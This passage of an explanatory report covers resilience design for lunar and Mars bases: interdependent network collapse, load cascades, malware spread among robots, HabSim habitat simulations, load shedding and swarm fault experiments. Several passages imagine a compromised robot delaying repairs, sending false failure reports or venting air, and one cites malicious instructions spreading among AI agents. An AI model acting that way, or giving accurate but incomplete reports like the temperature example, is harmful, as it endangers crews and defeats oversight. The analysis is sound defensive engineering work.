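| 2 | Relays 1, 2 and 3 | Relays 1 and 2 have no power, and relay 3's only link ran to relay 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Cabinets 3 and 4 | Cabinet 3 gets no orders, and cabinet 4's only cable ran to it | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Relay 4 | It has no power | 5, 6 |

The rover hit one cabinet, and the base lost four of its six pairs. If the power cabinets had not needed the relays, the power network would have lost only cabinets 1 and 2. One extra cable between cabinets 1 and 6 would have limited the loss to pair 2.

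Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for very large networks with random links. If each node in a single network has four links on average, a node reached along one link has an average of four further links. When a fraction *p* of the nodes survive, those further links lead to an average of 4*p* survivors. A large cluster can exist only if that number is above one, so a single network has no large cluster when fewer than 25 percent of its nodes survive. For two fully dependent networks with the same average number of links, the limit is 2.4554 divided by that average, or about 61 percent.

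If 60 percent of the nodes survive the initial damage, a single network still has 53 percent of its nodes in the working cluster, and the damage stops there. With two dependent networks, the equations give 53 percent after the first step, then 43, 39 and 36. From the sixth step to the tenth, the cluster shrinks by less than two percentage points per step, and an operator might think the worst was over. Then the losses grow again, and at about the fifteenth step nothing is left.

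The main danger in this model is sudden collapse. A single network shrinks smoothly toward nothing as damage increases, but two dependent networks still have about 31 percent of their nodes working just above the limit and none just below it. Highly connected nodes usually make a single network robust against random failures, but they don't help here because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

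The figure of 61 percent is no use as a design rule for a base, because the theory is exact only for very large networks. In a finite network, chance decides the outcome when the damage is near the limit. The range of damage over which chance matters is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, so it is wide for a network with a few dozen nodes.

### Weakening the dependence

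*Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. Failures still pass back and forth, but below a certain level of dependence the working cluster shrinks gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. For networks with an average of four links per node, a formula in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2016) puts that level at half of the nodes. So if more than half of the power cabinets could run without orders, and more than half of the relays without outside power, there would be no sudden collapse.

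That encouraging result assumes links between random nodes, but the cables and pipes of a base mostly join neighbors. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports simulations of two square grids, each 4,000 nodes on a side. The grids collapsed suddenly at every level of dependence tested, down to one node in five, and the theory predicts the same for any level above zero. A real base would have both long and local links, so it probably falls between the two cases.

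Yuan and colleagues also tried giving some nodes their own backup, which keeps those nodes running and supports their clusters even when the clusters are cut off. In two random networks that fully depend on each other, backing up about 17.6 percent of the nodes in each prevents sudden collapse, regardless of the average number of links per node. The required share rises with the number of networks. For three that fully depend on one another, such as power, data and cooling water, their formula gives about 35 percent.

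They chose the reinforced nodes at random, but a designer can get better results by choosing them deliberately. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, recommends making the most connected nodes independent first. In *SPARC* (2026), Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues tested ways of choosing which substations to harden, using a map of the European power grid and the internet exchanges it feeds. They counted each building an exchange operates from as a separate site. A simulated attacker who disabled ten substations could take 167 of these sites offline. Hardening ten substations cut that number to 80 when they were chosen by the best standard ranking method, and to 47 when they were chosen by a method the researchers designed for the purpose. The best choice of substations also changed with the kind of threat, so a base that prepares for random breakdowns may protect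 the wrong equipment against an intruder.

### When working equipment takes over the load

Suppose three pumps circulate cooling water, each running at 60 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other two go up to 90 percent and keep running. If all three had been running at 70 percent, the remaining two would need to run at 105 percent and might trip too, even though neither was broken or infected.

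In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) use a model from physics to study how failure spreads. Load is represented by grains of sand that fall on random nodes, and each node can hold as many grains as it has links. A node that exceeds its limit topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbors. A few grains vanish on the way, so the sand doesn't pile up forever.

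In the main simulation, each of two networks had 2,000 nodes with three internal links apiece, and some nodes also had a link to the other network. As the share of these nodes rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance that a cascade would spread to more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent, because the neighboring network absorbed the excess load. Above that share, the risk rose again because more of the neighbor's cascades crossed over and diverted load returned more easily. Each new link also raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the system held more load that could spread in a cascade.

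The best number of links therefore depends on what the designer wants to protect. Adding links modestly increased the size of the largest cascades across the two networks combined, while complete separation was best at preventing the smallest cascades. A few links make sense if the residents can survive in any one of the three pressure zones, because they reduce the chance of losing a given zone. If the residents need all three, the total damage across the zones matters more.

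The best number of connections also differs between neighboring networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the weaker one did best with about 5 percent of its nodes linked to the other network, and the stronger one with about 30 percent. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and are joined by only eight lines. A few connections again made one grid's largest cascades smaller.

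These percentages don't apply directly to lunar wiring. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that sand doesn't obey the laws that govern electric current. Their model also adds load at random, whereas an intruder can choose where to add it. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* describes another overload model, in which losing the most heavily loaded node can bring down a network with little spare capacity, while losing a random node rarely does. A compromised robot that targets the busiest pump or cable can therefore do more harm than the averages indicate.

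### When one robot infects another

Malicious software can spread through healthy equipment that has plenty of spare capacity. The usual way to estimate how far it will spread comes from the study of disease and uses *R*, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects while nearly all the others are still clean. The outbreak dies out if *R* is below one and may take hold if *R* is above one.

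Suppose that *R* is 2 in the example base, that any robot can reach any other, and that the malware works on both makes. Let *A* be the fraction of robots infected by the end. The derivation in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* goes as follows:

1. With 30 robots, 30*A* become infected, and each sends the malware to two others on average. That makes 60*A* transmissions.
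2. Spread over 30 robots, this is 2*A* transmissions per robot.
3. If the transmissions land at random, the chance that a robot receives none is e^(−2*A*).
4. The robots that receive none are the ones that stay clean, so *A* = 1 − e^(−2*A*).

Starting with *A* = 1 on the right-hand side gives 0.865. Putting each result back in gives 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at about 0.797. If the outbreak takes hold, it therefore infects about 24 of the 30 robots.

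An outbreak may not take hold, because the first robot may infect no others. *A weighted configuration model and inhomogeneous epidemics* (2011) explains that, in the simplest version of the model, the chance that an outbreak takes hold equals the fraction of the population it finally infects. With *R* = 2, about one outbreak in five dies out early. An intruder who starts with two robots fails only about 4 percent of the time, and one who fails can try again. These formulas are for large populations, so 24 infected robots is a rough average for a fleet of thirty.

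Sealing the three zones, so that no data or shared tools pass between them, limits the malware to the ten robots in the zone where it started. If those robots exchange data as often as before, but only with each other, *R* stays at 2 and about eight become infected. If they lose their contacts with the other zones without replacing them, each robot has nine possible targets instead of 29, and *R* falls to 2 × 9/29, or about 0.62. The outbreak then dies out after infecting fewer than three robots on average, counting the first.

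If a settlement uses two incompatible makes of robot and a flaw exists only in make A, an infected robot sends out just as much malware as before, but half of it goes to robots of make B and has no effect. *R* therefore falls from 2 to about 1. The same arithmetic applies to vaccination. According to *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, an outbreak can't take off if more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune, which for *R* = 2 is half. When exactly half are immune, the malware may still infect several robots before it dies out, but never more than the fifteen of make A, compared with a maximum of five in a sealed zone.

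Halving *R* is enough only because *R* is 2. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates values from 2.0 to 4.2 for malicious instructions spreading among AI software agents, assuming that each agent contacts five others per cycle. At 4.2, using two makes would lower *R* only to 2.1, and an outbreak that took hold would infect about twelve of the fifteen make A robots.

A designer can make two makes of robot better at limiting an attack by controlling which robots exchange data. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) describes earlier work that assigns software so that neighboring machines run different versions. In the base, robots of make A could exchange data only with robots of make B. An attack that exploits a flaw in one make would then not spread past the first robot it infected, unless a robot of the other make passed on the malicious message without being infected itself.

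Sealing also has to happen early. If each infected robot infects two more within a minute, the total goes from one to three, seven and fifteen in three minutes, and most of the fleet is infected after four. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) proposes cutting off an infected robot within ten seconds of detecting it, and finds that current designs have no coordinated way to quarantine robots. It also counts robots within Bluetooth range of each other as linked, so an infection may still have a path between robots after the main network is turned off. Keeping data links between zones closed, and opening them only for a particular exchange, is safer than relying on an alarm to close them.

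### Why better physics reversed the result

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, concluded that connecting power and data equipment more can reduce the risk of cascading failure, even though dependence can bring down both networks.

They used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and gave it a communication network of similar shape. They then knocked out 5 percent of the nodes at random, a thousand times for each setting, and varied the share of power nodes with a link to the communication network. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added link made things worse. Korkali and colleagues compared it with three models that calculate how electricity reroutes itself when a line fails:

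- In the "ideal" grid, the communication equipment has reliable batteries and keeps working through a power failure. More links made the grid more robust.
- In the "non-ideal" grid, communication equipment may fail when its local power does. A power node that has lost half its load, for example, takes its communication partner down with a probability of one half. More links still helped.
- The "vulnerable" grid adds one further rule: when a communication node fails, the generators and loads at its partner shut down immediately. More links then did harm.

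In the last comparison, the vulnerable grid has the same power physics and useful communication links as the non-ideal one. The two differ by a single rule, which is the most important assumption because it was enough to reverse the result.

The models differ in two other assumptions. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, links between the networks can only transmit failure. In the Polish simulation, a control center used such links once per simulated minute to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines tripped. Buldyrev's model also treats every small cluster as failed, whereas the power models let a cut-off part of the grid keep running if it can balance generation and demand.

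When modeled without a communication network, the Polish grid was more fragile under realistic power flow than in a simple model where failures spread only to neighbors. Rerouted power can overload a line far from the original fault.

Some physical evidence supports the dependence model. Shnerb (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, cites experiments in which layers of superconducting material, coupled by heat, showed the main features of the predicted collapse. This confirms that the mathematics describes a real physical process, though a superconductor has no control center that can intervene. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that infrastructure models based only on network shape can mislead, because failures also depend on how the equipment operates.

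Korkali and colleagues have the better case for power grids. Their result also gives the base a clear rule: a breaker or pump that loses contact with its controllers should keep operating safely on its own. But they assume that communication equipment has only crash faults, not Byzantine ones. A compromised control center could use the same links to cut power to the air circulation, and each additional link would put more equipment within its reach. The benefit of links to the control system outweighs this risk only if the equipment also rejects commands approved by too few controllers.

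The models also describe different kinds of link. Malware spreads over data links, but zones 1 and 2 can share load over a plain power cable with a manual switch, which can't carry malware. A base can therefore keep its zones' data networks separate and still let the zones share power, as long as the switch can't be operated over the data network.

### What isolation costs

A zone that cuts itself off has to run on its own resources. Shreedhar and colleagues describe what happened when parts of Earth's power grids separated. In April 2025 a cascade of failures cut the Iberian Peninsula off from the rest of the European grid, and the peninsula lost all power. Italy's grid collapsed in the same way in 2003. In 2006 the continental grid split into three islands within 15 seconds, but the islands kept running. An island's survival depends on whether its generation matches its load at the moment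 of separation.

They also simulated the loss of the 5 percent most central substations in Europe. This directly cut power to only 0.1 percent of internet exchange sites. After the grid split into islands, the share rose to 8.8 percent if the islands survived as they did in 2006, and to 51.7 percent if they collapsed as they did in 2003 and 2025. A settlement's zones would be far smaller and have fewer generators, so a mismatch between supply and demand is at least as likely. A zone that normally imports a third of its power has to shed a third of its load when its breaker opens.

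Stored supplies run out as well. The industry standard for data centers requires fuel for 12 hours, but the Iberian outage lasted 16 hours in Spain. A site with only the required fuel and no delivery would have lost power four hours before the outage ended. NASA's first power systems on the Moon have to get through more than 120 hours of darkness, and a zone with a 12-hour battery could run independently for less than a tenth of that time.

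Duplicating supplies adds weight. Suppose an emergency in one zone uses 100 kg of oxygen. A base with shared pipes could keep one 100 kg reserve and send it wherever the emergency is. Three sealed zones would each need their own reserve, for a total of 300 kg. The extra 200 kg is more than the average cargo per landing in the first phase of NASA's plan.

Separation also leaves more equipment idle. Suppose a base has three zones that each need one air scrubber. If the zones share air ducts, four scrubbers cover the failure of any one, and a quarter of the capacity is spare. Sealed zones need two scrubbers each, or six in all, and half of the capacity is spare. Local supplies do help when shared ones fail. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a study in which placing small generators near pumping stations made a water system 13 percent more resilient, and another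 in which storage made a gas system 29.5 percent more resilient. A base would have to weigh such gains against the other equipment it could launch instead.

The third drawback of separation is that it slows help. Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, built an automatic quarantine for a network of three small robots and a controller. When a robot was marked as infected, a gateway blocked all traffic to and from it. The controller sent 17 test messages to a quarantined robot, and none got through. This stops the malware from spreading over that network, but the controller also can't order the robot to stop, ask where it is or send it clean software. For a robot with wheels, it would be better to leave open one channel that carries only a stop command.

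The test gives little evidence of the system's speed in a real attack. The researchers set the infection marks themselves rather than waiting for a detector to find an intruder, and by default the system checked the marks only every five minutes. The system also relied on a cloud service. If that service stayed on Earth, a base on Mars would wait at least another six minutes for the reply, so a settlement would need to run it locally.

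Robots that come to help from another zone need checking too, or they may bring in the infection. If the check takes 15 minutes per robot and the hatch area has room for one at a time, four robots need an hour to get in. That delay may be acceptable for a failed pump. For a leak that leaves 40 minutes of air, the crew would have to let at least two through unchecked, or manage with the robots already inside.

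## Simulations of damage and repair in space habitats

The 40 minutes of air in the last example is an invented figure, but HabSim, a simulator built by the Purdue-led institute RETHi, calculates such figures for a lunar habitat. It is closer to a real settlement than the network models are because it tracks damage through the wall, air, power supply and life support, and includes a repair robot. The simulated robot never acts against its commands, so HabSim can only show which weaknesses a compromised robot might exploit.

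### From a hole in the wall to the cabin air

In *HabSim*, Azimi, Lund and colleagues simulate a small dome under a layer of lunar soil, with a sliding door between its two rooms. Separate models of the soil layer, the structure, the air, life support, power, communications and the robot exchange values throughout a run. For instance, the structure model supplies the size of any hole, and the power model supplies the heat its equipment gives off. When the diagnostic software reports damage, the command system sends the robot to make repairs in an order the user has set. Users can simulate micrometeorite strikes, fires, moonquakes, airlock leaks, reactor coolant leaks and sensor failures, which together can damage 28 components. The life support model covers only temperature and pressure control, so a run can't show carbon dioxide building up.

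For each room, the model keeps an account of the air:

rate of change = air supplied − air vented − air leaked ± air through the door

A similar account covers heat. Solving the two together gives the room's pressure and temperature.

Rhee and Ziviani traced the effects of a simulated micrometeorite strike through this system in *Design Evaluation of Resilient Deep Space Habitats with a Numerical Habitat Simulator*. The strike, at the highest of five intensity levels, occurs ten minutes into the run. It makes a hole 7 cm in radius and damages the life-support equipment behind the wall. Air escapes, taking heat with it. The damaged tank and supply valve replace the air slowly, and the damaged compressor, fans and heaters become less efficient. Their power demand changes, which changes how much heat the power equipment releases and affects the cabin temperature again.

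The temperature soon returned to normal, before the robot had worked on the heaters, because so little air was left that even a damaged heater could warm it. Rhee and Ziviani point out that this isn't a truly healthy condition. A robot that reported only the temperature would be accurate but would leave out that there was too little air to breathe.

### Six repair orders

The robot closes the hole by minute 15 and starts on the life-support equipment at minute 25. Rhee and Ziviani tried all six possible orders for repairing three groups of equipment: cooling, heating and pressure control. They then scored how far conditions strayed from what the habitat needs. With a crew inside, pressure is acceptable between 70 and 102 kilopascals and hazardous below 37. Without a crew, the two lower limits are 65 and 10. The score, *PS*, is 1 in the acceptable range. When pressure is too low, it is

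*PS* = 1 − *w* × (acceptable limit − pressure) / (acceptable limit − hazardous limit)

Here *w* is 0.5 between the two limits and 1 below the hazardous one, and *PS* can't go below zero. The lowest score under the limits for an empty habitat was about 0.6, or roughly 21 kilopascals, a fifth of normal pressure. The same pressure scores zero under the crew's limits.

They used two measures of resilience, both of which should be low. The first is recovery time, *t*ᵣ − *t*ₑ, where *t*ₑ is the moment of the strike and *t*ᵣ is the moment when the score is back to normal. The second is resilience loss, ∫ (1 − *PS*(*t*)) d*t* over the whole run, which is the area between a perfect score and the actual one. For pressure, the results were:

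| Order of repair | Recovery, no crew | Loss, no crew | Recovery, crew | Loss, crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, heating, pressure | 105.4 | 215.1 | 114.5 | 156.4 |
| Cooling, pressure, heating | 101.5 | 216.0 | 110.5 | 160.2 |
| Heating, cooling, pressure | 105.4 | 215.1 | 114.5 | 156.4 |
| Heating, pressure, cooling | 89.6 | 219.6 | 98.5 | 171.8 |
| Pressure, cooling, heating | 85.6 | 220.9 | 94.4 | 175.7 |
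| Pressure, heating, cooling | 85.6 | 221.0 | 94.4 | 175.8 |

The recovery times must be in minutes, since no other unit fits a 200-minute run. The loss figures can't be in minutes, because they go above 200 and a run can't lose more time than it lasts, so they are useful at most for comparing one order with another.

Repairing pressure control first restores pressure about 20 minutes sooner but results in a higher loss. Rhee and Ziviani give more weight to the loss. For an empty habitat, they choose to repair cooling first, then heating, then pressure control. For a crewed habitat, they choose either that order or heating first, then cooling, then pressure control.

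That advice rests on weak figures. For an empty habitat, the losses differ by less than 3 percent, and the study gives no physical reason why fixing the pressure equipment first should make the pressure score worse overall. The losses are also smaller with a crew than without one. Because the crew's limits are stricter, the formula can't produce that result from the same pressure data, so at least one set of losses is probably wrong. The recovery times look more reliable, and restoring pressure 20 minutes sooner seems the better choice when people are inside.

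The six runs are identical up to minute 25, and the worst has happened by then. If the leak slows in proportion to the remaining pressure, cabin pressure falls below the crew's limit of 37 kilopascals a little over three minutes after the strike, and another two or three minutes' delay in closing the hole would bring it below 10 kilopascals. A compromised robot could therefore do much more harm by reaching the hole late than by repairing the heaters in the wrong order.

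These times don't transfer directly to a real base, because HabSim's habitat is one-fifth of full size. If every dimension were five times as large, including the hole's, the habitat would hold 125 times as much air and the hole's area would be 25 times as large, so the air would last about five times as long. With the same 7 cm hole, the air would last about 125 times as long.

Doing one repair well may not be enough either. *HabSim*, a Purdue University project web page, describes a simulated strike on a previously empty habitat as a crew was moving in. No single response restored normal conditions. The best plan combined cleaning dust off the reactor's radiators with compensating for the lost heat and pressure. A robot that did most of its jobs properly but skipped one could still delay the recovery.

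### What closing the door does

In the model, closing the door stops air from flowing between the rooms, and each room then has its own pressure. Azimi and colleagues simulate a strike on the room with the power equipment at 500 seconds, with the door closing at 600. The pressure in the damaged room falls to 3 kilopascals. The other room loses some air and cools to about 5 °C before the door closes, but loses no more air through the leak afterwards.

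The robot in that run went to the batteries first, because life support needed power to make up for the leak. It finished closing the hole 760 seconds after the strike. The door had preserved a room for the crew in the meantime, but they couldn't reach the airlock and would probably have had no meals or experiments until the repairs were done.

Rhee and Ziviani also simulated an undamaged habitat with the door between its two rooms shut throughout. The pressures in the rooms moved independently, but the temperatures drew together because one heat pump cooled both rooms. A fault in that pump would affect both rooms even with the door shut, so a fully separate zone needs its own cooling as well as its own air.

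Another paper, *HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025), simulates a fire in a room whose door is left open. The fire starts at 300 seconds, and 50 seconds later the room is too hot for people. By 900 seconds, heat coming through the doorway has made the neighboring room so warm that the batteries lose 60 percent of their efficiency. A robot then puts the fire out, and by 1,700 seconds everything is back to normal. The run shows how the heat spreads, but the paper doesn't report the same fire with the door shut, so we can't tell how much of the damage closing it would have prevented.

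HabSim's door also works every time, because it isn't among the 28 components that a user can damage and no robot ever freezes in the doorway. The runs therefore show the most that a door can achieve.

### Diagnosis on site and from Earth

Somebody has to notice the damage before the door can close or the robot can set off. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, in *HabSim-HMS*, describe a testbed for this part of the work, which covers 30 kinds of failure and more than 50 streams of measurements. It works as follows:

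1. For each component, diagnostic software estimates the probability of each level of damage.
2. The testbed averages these estimates over time, so that a momentary jump doesn't raise an alarm, and compares the result with a threshold. The component passes or fails.
3. A table lists which failures would make which tests fail. A failed test throws suspicion on at least one failure, and a failure is cleared when all the tests linked to it pass.
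4. A scheduler picks a repair according to the user's priorities and sends the robot.

The third step matters when an intruder sends false reports. If five tests can reveal a leak, the intruder has to falsify all five to hide it, whereas one false pass is enough if only one test can reveal it. A designer could use the same table to find failures whose detection depends on a single sensor or one robot's report, and add a second source for each.

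The testbed also includes a control room on Earth that receives its data late. In Krishnan and colleagues' example, a meteorite disables the nuclear generator, which supplies 1.5 of the habitat's 2 kW. The operator on Earth sees a forecast that the battery is running low and switches off the heating and cooling to save it. The battery starts to charge, but the next forecast shows the temperature becoming critical before another exchange of messages can be completed, so the operator has to switch the heating and cooling back on early. This single illustrative run doesn't compare an operator on Earth with one on site, but it shows that a distant operator has to act on forecasts.

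Dyke's *Human-Centered Autonomous Resilient Space Habitats* compares a design that diagnoses faults in the habitat without delay to one that diagnoses them on Earth, with a delay of 15 or 30 minutes. Both designs must handle damage to the soil layer, first alone and then together with a leak in the cooling system. With diagnosis in the habitat, the command system is alerted to the fault, sends the robot to inspect it and then orders the repair. If the diagnosis happens on Earth, the robot can't start until the delayed answer arrives.

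Vaccino and colleagues simulated 100 fires in a one-fifth-scale habitat, combining ten rates of spread with ten detection times. Irreversible damage began when the fire spread at 1.04 mm per second and detection took longer than 470 seconds, or just under eight minutes. In this model, a diagnosis that took 15 minutes would come too late for such a fire, even if it were perfect.

Experiments with people suggest the same thing. A presentation by NASA (2022) cites one study in which teams took significantly longer to repair failures when communication was delayed. In another, crews with delays of 300 seconds or more performed about as well as crews with no contact. Communication delays to Mars are that long most of the time. For a base at the lunar South Pole, NASA expects a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds, compared with three for Apollo, so people on Earth could still diagnose most faults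 there.

The space station relies on real-time help from a large team of experts on the ground, as Parisi, Panontin and colleagues note in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (2023). Such a team is useful against a compromised robot as well as a broken pump, because it could compare the robot's report with other data on computers that the robot can't reach. A Mars settlement would have to do most of this locally, on machines that share a network with the robots. It should still send the raw data to Earth, because a late second opinion may reveal an intruder that a local check missed.

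### Shedding loads in a planned order

HabSim's power system brings nuclear, solar and battery power to a common voltage on one direct-current line, called a bus. Three converters then supply life support, monitoring and everything else. When power runs short, the habitat can therefore cut off the last group and keep the first two running.

The bus is the weak point, because a short circuit there cuts power to all three groups, regardless of their priority. The usual remedy is to divide the bus into sections with breakers between them. In the example base, each of the three zones could have its own section and battery, with the sections joined in a ring. Feed A enters in zone 1 and feed B in zone 3. If a robot damages the bus in zone 2, the breakers at both ends of that section open, and zones 1 and 3 keep their power. If feed A then fails, feed B can still supply zone 1 through the direct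 link between zones 3 and 1.

Sectioning confines a short circuit, but it doesn't create power. Suppose that each feed can deliver 30 kW and that the base normally uses 50. When one feed fails, the base has to shed at least 20 kW. The following table adds invented loads to the shedding order suggested earlier for this base, and continues it past the laboratory:

| Step | What goes off | Power saved | Load left |
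|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | – | 50 kW |
| 1 | Soil processing | 14 kW | 36 kW |
| 2 | Routine robot charging | 8 kW | 28 kW |
| 3 | Laboratory | 5 kW | 23 kW |
| 4 | Galley, washing and most lighting | 4 kW | 19 kW |
| 5 | Half of the heating and cooling | 4 kW | 15 kW |
| 6 | Charging for repair robots | 2 kW | 13 kW |

The remaining 13 kW runs the air circulation and carbon dioxide removal, the other half of the heating and cooling, and the sensors, breaker controllers and radios. The base never cuts power to these loads on purpose. Monitoring has to stay on because without it nobody could tell whether the air was still safe.

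Losing one feed takes the base to step 2, and the residents would hardly notice. If both feeds fail and the three batteries hold a total of 120 kWh, the base can run for 2.4 hours at full load, 4.3 hours after step 2 or about nine hours after step 6. This graceful degradation gives the crew nearly seven extra hours to restore a feed. The base would still need far more storage to get through 120 hours of lunar darkness, which would take 1,560 kWh even at the step 6 load of 13 kW.

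Two of the choices are debatable. The first is keeping the repair robots' chargers on until step 6, in case a robot has to fix the failed feed. If the crew suspects the robots, the chargers should be turned off first. The second is when to turn off heating and cooling. They can go off only for a while, as the operator in Krishnan and colleagues' example discovered, and their share of the load changes with the time of day. In Rhee and Ziviani's undamaged habitat, cooling took about 1.2 kW during the lunar day, while the heaters could draw 5 kW at night, so a base needs one order for the day and another for the night.

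A compromised robot can also exploit the shedding order by falsely reporting a failed feed, which can make the base shed loads for no reason. On a direct-current bus, an overload shows up as falling voltage, which each breaker can measure at its own terminals, so the breakers don't need a robot's report. The early steps can safely be automatic, since a false alarm there would lose only some soil processing and charging time. Steps 5 and 6 should require a vote of the breaker controllers or a decision by the crew.

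### What the hardware has tested

RETHi also has a physical habitat in a laboratory at Purdue University. The university calls it quarter-scale, while Azimi and colleagues give the scale of both the simulation and the laboratory structure as one-fifth. Collazo Carballude's *Modeling and Experimental Validation of a Resilient Extraterrestrial Habitat Interior Environment* describes an inflatable bladder, an aluminum dome and panels that a chiller can hold at any temperature from −40 to 60 °C. A regulator controls the pressure in the bladder, and a heat pump controls the temperature. Computer models simulate the parts of the habitat that the laboratory doesn't have.

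Collazo Carballude compared measurements from this equipment with HabSim's model of the interior air and used the measurements to correct the model's figures for heat flow through the structure. This supports the part of HabSim that calculates pressure and temperature from leaks and heat. The panels' temperature range is much narrower than the −130 to 130 °C that Azimi and colleagues simulate outside the habitat.

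Rhee and Ziviani say the initial effects of each disruption are hypothetical. At intensity level 4, for example, a strike cuts the compressor's coolant flow by 40 percent, a figure the modelers chose. They suggest calibrating such figures against experiments and spacecraft records. Until then, HabSim is a better guide to where damage spreads than to how much there will be.

The laboratory's next task is to test recovery. Space Settlement Progress reports that the combined testbed, HARSH, is meant to show whether a habitat can recover on its own from disruptions in real hardware. Dyke, who leads the institute, considers real equipment essential for revealing the difficulties.

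### A repair robot that never turns hostile

None of these HabSim studies models a hostile repair robot. Azimi and colleagues assume that the robot is "deterministic and ideal", always has enough charge and doesn't depend on the habitat's power. There is also only one robot, so HabSim can't show whether a second would catch or undo the first one's bad repairs. When a communication node fails, the simulated network removes it. That handles a crash fault, but not a node that keeps sending plausible but false data.

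Some of the existing settings can imitate a compromised robot. With a repair rate of zero, the robot stays at the hole without repairing it. With the wrong priorities, it cleans solar panels during an air leak. A sensor with a constant bias imitates a robot that always misreports its readings by the same amount. An intruder could wait for a real emergency before doing any of this, and the leak and fire runs show how few minutes of delay would be enough.

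HabSim is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. Users can add chance by drawing the inputs at random, as Vaccino and colleagues did with their fires. *A Computational Framework for Making Early Design Decisions in Deep Space Habitats*, by Behjat, Liu and colleagues, describes RETHi's faster design tool, which also allows random disruptions. But random draws are a poor model of an intruder, who would look for the worst combination of time, place and action. A deterministic simulator is well suited to that search, and Rhee and Ziviani recommend HabSim for worst-case analysis. Researchers would first have to give the robot harmful actions, such as venting air or standing in the doorway, as well as repairs.

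## Laboratory experiments with broken and lying robots

HabSim's repair robot never breaks down or sends a false report. Other researchers have studied groups in which some robots do, both in simulation and with small robots on a laboratory floor. In their experiments, a broken robot did the most harm when others depended on it or had to get past it. Groups could usually outvote a few lying robots, but voting took minutes and didn't help against robots that blocked the others' path.

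### When half-working is worse than dead

Swarm robotics studies large groups of simple robots that work without a central controller. Although such a group has robots to spare, Bjerknes and Winfield found in 2013, building on work that Winfield and Nembrini published in 2006, that the harm from a breakdown depends on how the robot fails. In these studies, robots moved toward a light while staying close together. A completely dead robot was a minor problem because the others left it behind. A robot whose wheels had failed but which still signaled to its neighbors could hold back the whole group, because the others kept trying to stay near it.

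Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) call this result somewhat counterintuitive in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*. A settlement could easily have the same problem. If a robot in zone 2 can no longer drive but still accepts repair jobs, no other robot will do those jobs.

O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated faults that develop gradually, such as dirt building up on a motor or a sensor. Many lunar robots would probably wear out this way. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 robots spent 15 minutes fetching objects across an arena ten meters square. In one version, each robot always had its position. In the other, a robot could calculate its position only while a chain of robots linked it to the base, and it stopped when the chain broke.

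In the open arena with known positions, ten robots typically brought back ten objects each. When two robots' motors failed, those two managed one object each, and the other eight still collected ten each. O'Keeffe then divided the middle of the arena into three corridors and made the robots rely on the chain. Ten healthy robots typically collected four objects each in this setup, but when two had motor failures, the other eight typically collected none.

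O'Keeffe describes two ways one robot's failure can stop others. A robot that breaks down in a corridor can block it, and a robot whose sensor range shrinks can strand those that depend on it for their position. Having more robots helped. In a group of twenty with four motor failures, the healthy robots collected five objects each, as many as when nothing was wrong.

The usual remedy for a half-working robot is to shut it down. O'Keeffe compared this with sending it back to base for repair while it could still drive. Shut-down robots became obstacles, and in the corridors they sometimes blocked the way completely, even though the base kept sending replacements. They also formed clusters in the open arena, because healthy robots took longer to get around an obstacle and so were more likely to fail beside it.

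With realistic fault detection, early return beat shutdown in every case but one, usually by 64 percent or more. Much of that advantage came from the timing of the alarms. The software raised them early enough for a robot to drive home, which was too early for a robot that would be shut down and abandoned. When O'Keeffe gave the shutdown method ideal timing, the two methods usually performed within a few percent of each other. Early return also saves the robot, which matters at a base where spare parts have to come by rocket.

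Early return works only if the faulty robot follows commands. A robot with a dusty motor will drive to the workshop when told to, but an intruder controlling a robot has no reason to send it in for inspection. The base would have to shut that robot down where it stands and then move it out of the way.

### Pushing a dead robot aside

Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, tested fault-tolerant coordination with real robots. Three working robots, each 32 cm long, carried pellets out of a three-meter tunnel for 30 minutes. A fourth, switched off, lay across the middle of the tunnel, which was wide enough for two robots side by side. The robots couldn't communicate and detected one another only by touch.

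Each robot kept a record of where along the tunnel it had bumped into other robots, and old contacts gradually faded. Working robots move about, so contacts with them are spread out, whereas a dead robot causes many contacts in one place. On the way in, a robot that met the suspected obstacle steered around it or turned back, because pushing would have moved the obstacle deeper into the tunnel. On the way out, the robot pushed the obstacle, and if it made no progress within a set time, it tried to get around instead.

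For the first ten minutes, these robots did no better than robots that only turned away or gave up. By the end, they had moved nearly twice as many pellets. In two of three trials, they left the dead robot where it was less in the way. Without the method, the working robots sometimes accidentally pushed it toward the digging site and made the blockage worse.

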